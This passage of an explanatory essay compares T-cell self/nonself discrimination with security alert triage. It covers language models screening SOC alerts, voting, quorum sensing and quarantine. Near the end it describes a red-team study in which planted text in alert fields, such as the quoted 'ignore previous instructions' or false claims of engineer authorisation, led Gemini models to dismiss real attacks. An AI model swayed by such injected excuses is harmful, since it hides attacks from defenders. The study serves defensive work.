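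The second signal that T cells need, which inflamed tissue provides, also acts as a second test. According to Mora and Walczak, a T cell that recognises a peptide without this signal can enter a state called anergy, in which it loses much of its ability to multiply. An anergic cell is less likely to raise a false alarm later.

### Language models as the second test

In a security operations centre, the second test is usually an analyst who checks each alert, and companies are now trying language models in that role. In the evidence so far, the models remove false alarms very well but can dismiss a large share of the attacks.

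Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from a staged attack. The model could search the surrounding logs before it dismissed an alert or passed it to an analyst. Tsegai and colleagues tried five common ways of organising its reasoning, and with each one the model missed at least 40% of the attack alerts.

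Many of these misses followed searches that found nothing. With one method, the model dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30% when at least one search returned records. An empty search may only mean that the model looked in the wrong place, so it is weak evidence that an alert is harmless.

Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among several copies of the model. Two gather evidence and propose a verdict, another looks for objections, and a separate judge decides. The judge can dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that it is harmless or the search has been thorough. Misses fell to 3.1%, or 7 alerts. The system passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, which implies about a dozen false alarms among the 1,022 harmless alerts. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from using the logs better rather than from lowering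 the threshold.

The test was easier than real work in one way, because two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that passed on only the alerts from those two rules would have missed 2% of the attack alerts. On a real network, ordinary visitors also trigger such rules.

Models do much better when they are given the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) used a benchmark that supplies a recording of the relevant network traffic with each alert. In one set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised all 50 real attacks and 46 of the 50 false alarms. In a smaller set, GPT-5 recognised four of the five attacks and all 30 false alarms.

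In Canale's simulation, two versions of Google's Gemini removed about 90% of the false alarms raised by earlier software. They also dismissed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks that the software had detected. Canale then improved the software and restricted the model. Alerts above a certain risk went straight to analysts, and the model could dismiss others only if it reported at least 90% confidence. False alarms fell from 17.8 a day to 5.8. The model could have dismissed every alert for 25 of the detected attacks, but it did so for none of them. In three further simulated runs, it did so for 4 of 23.

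### Voting

Taking a majority vote among several detectors can reduce both errors at once. Suppose three independent detectors each have a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 10%. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong, which happens 2.8% of the time for threats and for harmless items alike. With five such detectors, the majority is wrong 0.9% of the time.

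The quorum, the number of votes needed for an alarm, is itself a threshold. If one vote out of three is enough, the false-negative rate falls to 0.1% and the false-positive rate rises to 27%. If all three must agree, the two rates swap.

Voting reduces errors only if the detectors' errors are at least partly independent. If three detectors are each wrong 10% of the time and always make the same mistakes, any vote among them is also wrong 10% of the time. If half of each detector's errors are shared by all three and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time.

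The French mathematician Condorcet proposed in 1785 that a large enough group of independent voters, each somewhat better than chance, will almost always be right. If the voters are usually wrong, the majority is wrong even more often. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012) note in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* that real groups fail more often than Condorcet's result predicts.

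Tsegai and colleagues tested five methods, including a majority vote among three runs of the same model. The vote missed 54% of the attack alerts, while a single quick pass missed 40%. Different methods made more varied mistakes. Only 26 of the 225 attack alerts were missed by all five, though about nine would have been if the misses were independent. Raising an alarm whenever any method flagged an alert would have caught 88% of the attacks, but it would also have flagged 14% of the harmless alerts.

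Antivirus products share mistakes too, as Kaspersky's deliberately mislabelled files showed.

Voters who see each other's decisions aren't independent either. *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups* (Tump, Wolf and colleagues, 2022) simulated groups whose members could see earlier decisions. The penalty for missing a danger was up to four times the penalty for a false alarm. Members of small cooperative groups evolved a bias towards raising the alarm, as the smoke detector principle predicts, but members of large ones did not, because a few early false alarms set off a cascade of copying. When members competed for individual rewards, they evolved stronger biases, and the group did worse.

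Tump and colleagues cite a simple rule that, when members vote independently, the quorum should lie between the members' true-positive and false-positive rates. If each member flags 90% of threats and 60% of harmless items, a large group that decides by majority will flag nearly everything, but a quorum of three quarters will separate threats from harmless items well.

### How T cells reach a quorum

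Negative selection leaves many self-reactive T cells alive, and the body has so many T cells that some will respond to its own peptides. Levine (2014) estimated that if a single T cell could start an attack, the chance of avoiding autoimmunity would be about 1 in 10,000.

*Quorum sensing allows T cells to discriminate between self and nonself* (Butler, Kardar and Chakraborty, 2013) proposes that T cells decide collectively. Negative selection removes only some of the T cells that recognise a given self peptide, but this leaves fewer than recognise a typical foreign peptide. In the mathematical version in *Quantitative Immunology for Physicists* (2019), an average of Rp T cells respond to a foreign peptide, where R is the number of T cells and p is the chance that one of them recognises the peptide. For a self peptide the average is Rp(1 − x), where x is the share of the T cells recognising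 it that selection has removed. In both cases the variance in the number of T cells that respond equals the average.

Suppose that, on average, 60 T cells respond to a foreign peptide and 30 to a self peptide, because selection has removed half of those that respond to self. If an attack requires a quorum of 44 T cells, about 1% of self peptides will provoke one by chance and about 1% of foreign peptides will fail to. With ten times as many T cells and a quorum ten times as large, both errors would be negligible. Butler and colleagues put the best quorum at about 40 when 10 to 30 T cells recognise each self peptide and 50 to 100 recognise each foreign one. *Quantifying changes in the T cell receptor repertoire during thymic development* cites later experiments that found a minimum of about 30.

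T cells sense how many others are activated through a protein called interleukin-2. Activated T cells release it, and T cells need enough of it around them to multiply. According to MIT's lecture slides *Quorum sensing*, regulatory T cells take it up without making any. They can therefore stop a response that too few cells have joined.

This scheme is weak because the number of T cells that recognise a peptide before selection varies 10-fold to 100-fold between peptides. Mora and Walczak give the example of a self peptide that 200 T cells recognise before selection removes half of them. The self peptide then looks exactly like a foreign peptide that 100 T cells recognise. A fixed quorum can't separate the two, so the body must have some other evidence.

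Regulatory T cells may supply it, because they tend to bind self peptides more strongly than other T cells do. Furusawa and Yamaguchi (2016), in *Robust and Accurate Discrimination of Self/Non-Self Antigen Presentations*, simulated 1,000 cells that display peptides to both types. An ordinary T cell typically stayed bound to a foreign peptide 1.7 times as long as to a self peptide, and a regulatory T cell did the opposite. Binding times varied so much that a rule based on one T cell's binding would have had false positive and false negative rates adding up to at least 71%.

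The simulated population did much better. Regulatory T cells bound to a cell displaying peptides slowed the division of every T cell. When a foreign peptide became common, fewer regulatory T cells stayed bound, so they slowed division less, and the few ordinary T cells best at binding the peptide multiplied. When a self peptide became common, more regulatory T cells stayed bound and division stayed slow. Without regulatory T cells, no setting of the model separated the two cases as well.

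Suppression by regulatory T cells also causes false negatives. In Furusawa and Yamaguchi's model, a foreign peptide had little effect until about 10% of the cells displaying peptides carried it. The model distinguished self from foreign peptides well only if the regulatory T cells had a moderate preference for self peptides, because a strong preference suppressed the response to foreign peptides too. Furusawa and Yamaguchi chose many of the model's values without measurements to guide them, so the model shows that this mechanism could work, not that T cells depend on it.

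### Quarantine and limited responses

Quarantine allows time for the extra readings that cut errors sharply in the example with normal distributions. A security team can run a suspicious program in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer, and health officials can isolate a traveller until symptoms would have appeared.

Quarantine delays harmless suspects and can also hurt them. Schrom and colleagues point out that the first quarantine stations for ships' passengers in effect killed many of the people they held. A malicious program may also stay inactive until the quarantine ends. The altered SolarWinds update did nothing for two weeks, and other malicious programs check whether they are in a sandbox or wait for a signal from outside.

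Sometimes a defender can watch for longer before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long a company should wait after an intrusion signal, given that most signals come from ordinary users. In simulations, a simple version of this policy did better than acting based only on the probability of an intrusion or after a fixed number of signals.

A limited or reversible response reduces the harm from a false alarm without changing the evidence. At Axelsson's site, cutting that harm to a tenth lowers the best threshold on the likelihood ratio from 50 to 5. For a detector with one reading in the example, this raises sensitivity from 17% to 58% and the false-positive rate from 0.16% to 3.6%. Total harm falls by about a third, even though there are 23 times as many false alarms. This works only if the response is automatic, since no analyst could check them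 all.

Somayaji and Forrest's system-call delays are a response of this kind, and so is the repair of DNA that a restriction enzyme has cut by mistake. The body also limits how long many immune responses last. Mora and Walczak describe theories in which a stimulus activates T cells and then, more slowly, the cells that suppress them, so that the response to an unchanging stimulus fades. They point out that cytomegalovirus, a common and usually silent infection, is a difficulty for these theories because it provides a stable stimulus and yet occupies a growing share of a person's T cells.

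Some harm is irreversible, however. Slowing a program down protects files from gradual damage, but it does not help once a thief has copied them.

### Marking one class in advance

A defender who controls one of the two classes can mark its members, so a detector can check for the mark instead of having to find an existing difference between the classes. Bacteria mark their DNA with methyl groups, software publishers sign their programs, and developers of language models can watermark the text their models generate.

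Suppose 99.99% of harmless items carry a mark and 0.1% of threats obtain one. A threat is then about 10,000 times more likely than a harmless item to lack the mark. Flagging every unmarked item gives a false-positive rate of 0.01% and a false-negative rate of 0.1%, however similar the two classes are otherwise. These rates depend on how reliably the defender marks harmless items and how hard the mark is to steal or forge.

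Unmarked newcomers cause false positives if harmless items carry the mark and, as with watermarks, false negatives if the threats do.

An attacker who steals a mark that many defenders share can get past all of them. Schrom and colleagues describe several systems that avoid this by varying what an attacker would have to copy. Most modern operating systems place programs at random locations in memory, so an attack that relies on one computer's layout may fail on another. Some radios hop between frequencies in an order that only the legitimate parties know. People carry different versions of the MHC genes and so display different peptides from the same virus, which makes it hard for a virus to escape detection in everyone.

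### Opponents who adapt and decisions that can't wait

Every method here relies on figures that an opponent can change. Attackers can make attacks look more like normal activity, deliberately set off so many false alarms that an easy response becomes burdensome, or find a mistake that all the voters share. Schrom and colleagues note that attackers can also test many versions in private before launching the best one.

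Canale measured this for language models that check alerts. Another model played an attacker who could write text in a few places the checking model would read, such as a program's name or the stated reason for an action. The attacker learned only whether the alert had been dismissed and could then try again. Direct orders such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked, but believable excuses did, such as a claim that engineers had authorised a tool for an urgent repair.

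Within eight attempts, the attacker got the smaller Gemini model to dismiss 56% of the attacks it had previously caught. Limiting what the model could dismiss reduced this to 30%. With the larger model, the attacker succeeded in 17% of cases, or 8% with the limit. In the complete system, where an attack usually produced several alerts and the riskiest went straight to analysts, the attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time.

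A detector can miss attacks simply because they are new. Canale adjusted detection rules to sixteen kinds of attack, then wrote ten more kinds. The share of attacks that the rules caught fell from 85% to 22%, and the share caught by a more elaborate system that combined weak signals fell from 97% to 30%.

Second tests, quarantine and large votes also take time. The Gemini models needed one to six seconds per alert, which is acceptable for a few dozen alerts a day but not for the millions of events behind them. Canale also tested detectors with events arriving faster than they could be processed. Queuing the excess kept every detection but delayed alarms by hours or days. Discarding the excess kept the delay to about a minute but missed attacks in proportion to the number of events discarded. Performance-monitoring records made up 14% of events and contributed almost nothing to detection.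 Discarding only those records missed no attacks, but alarms still came late once the remaining events exceeded capacity.
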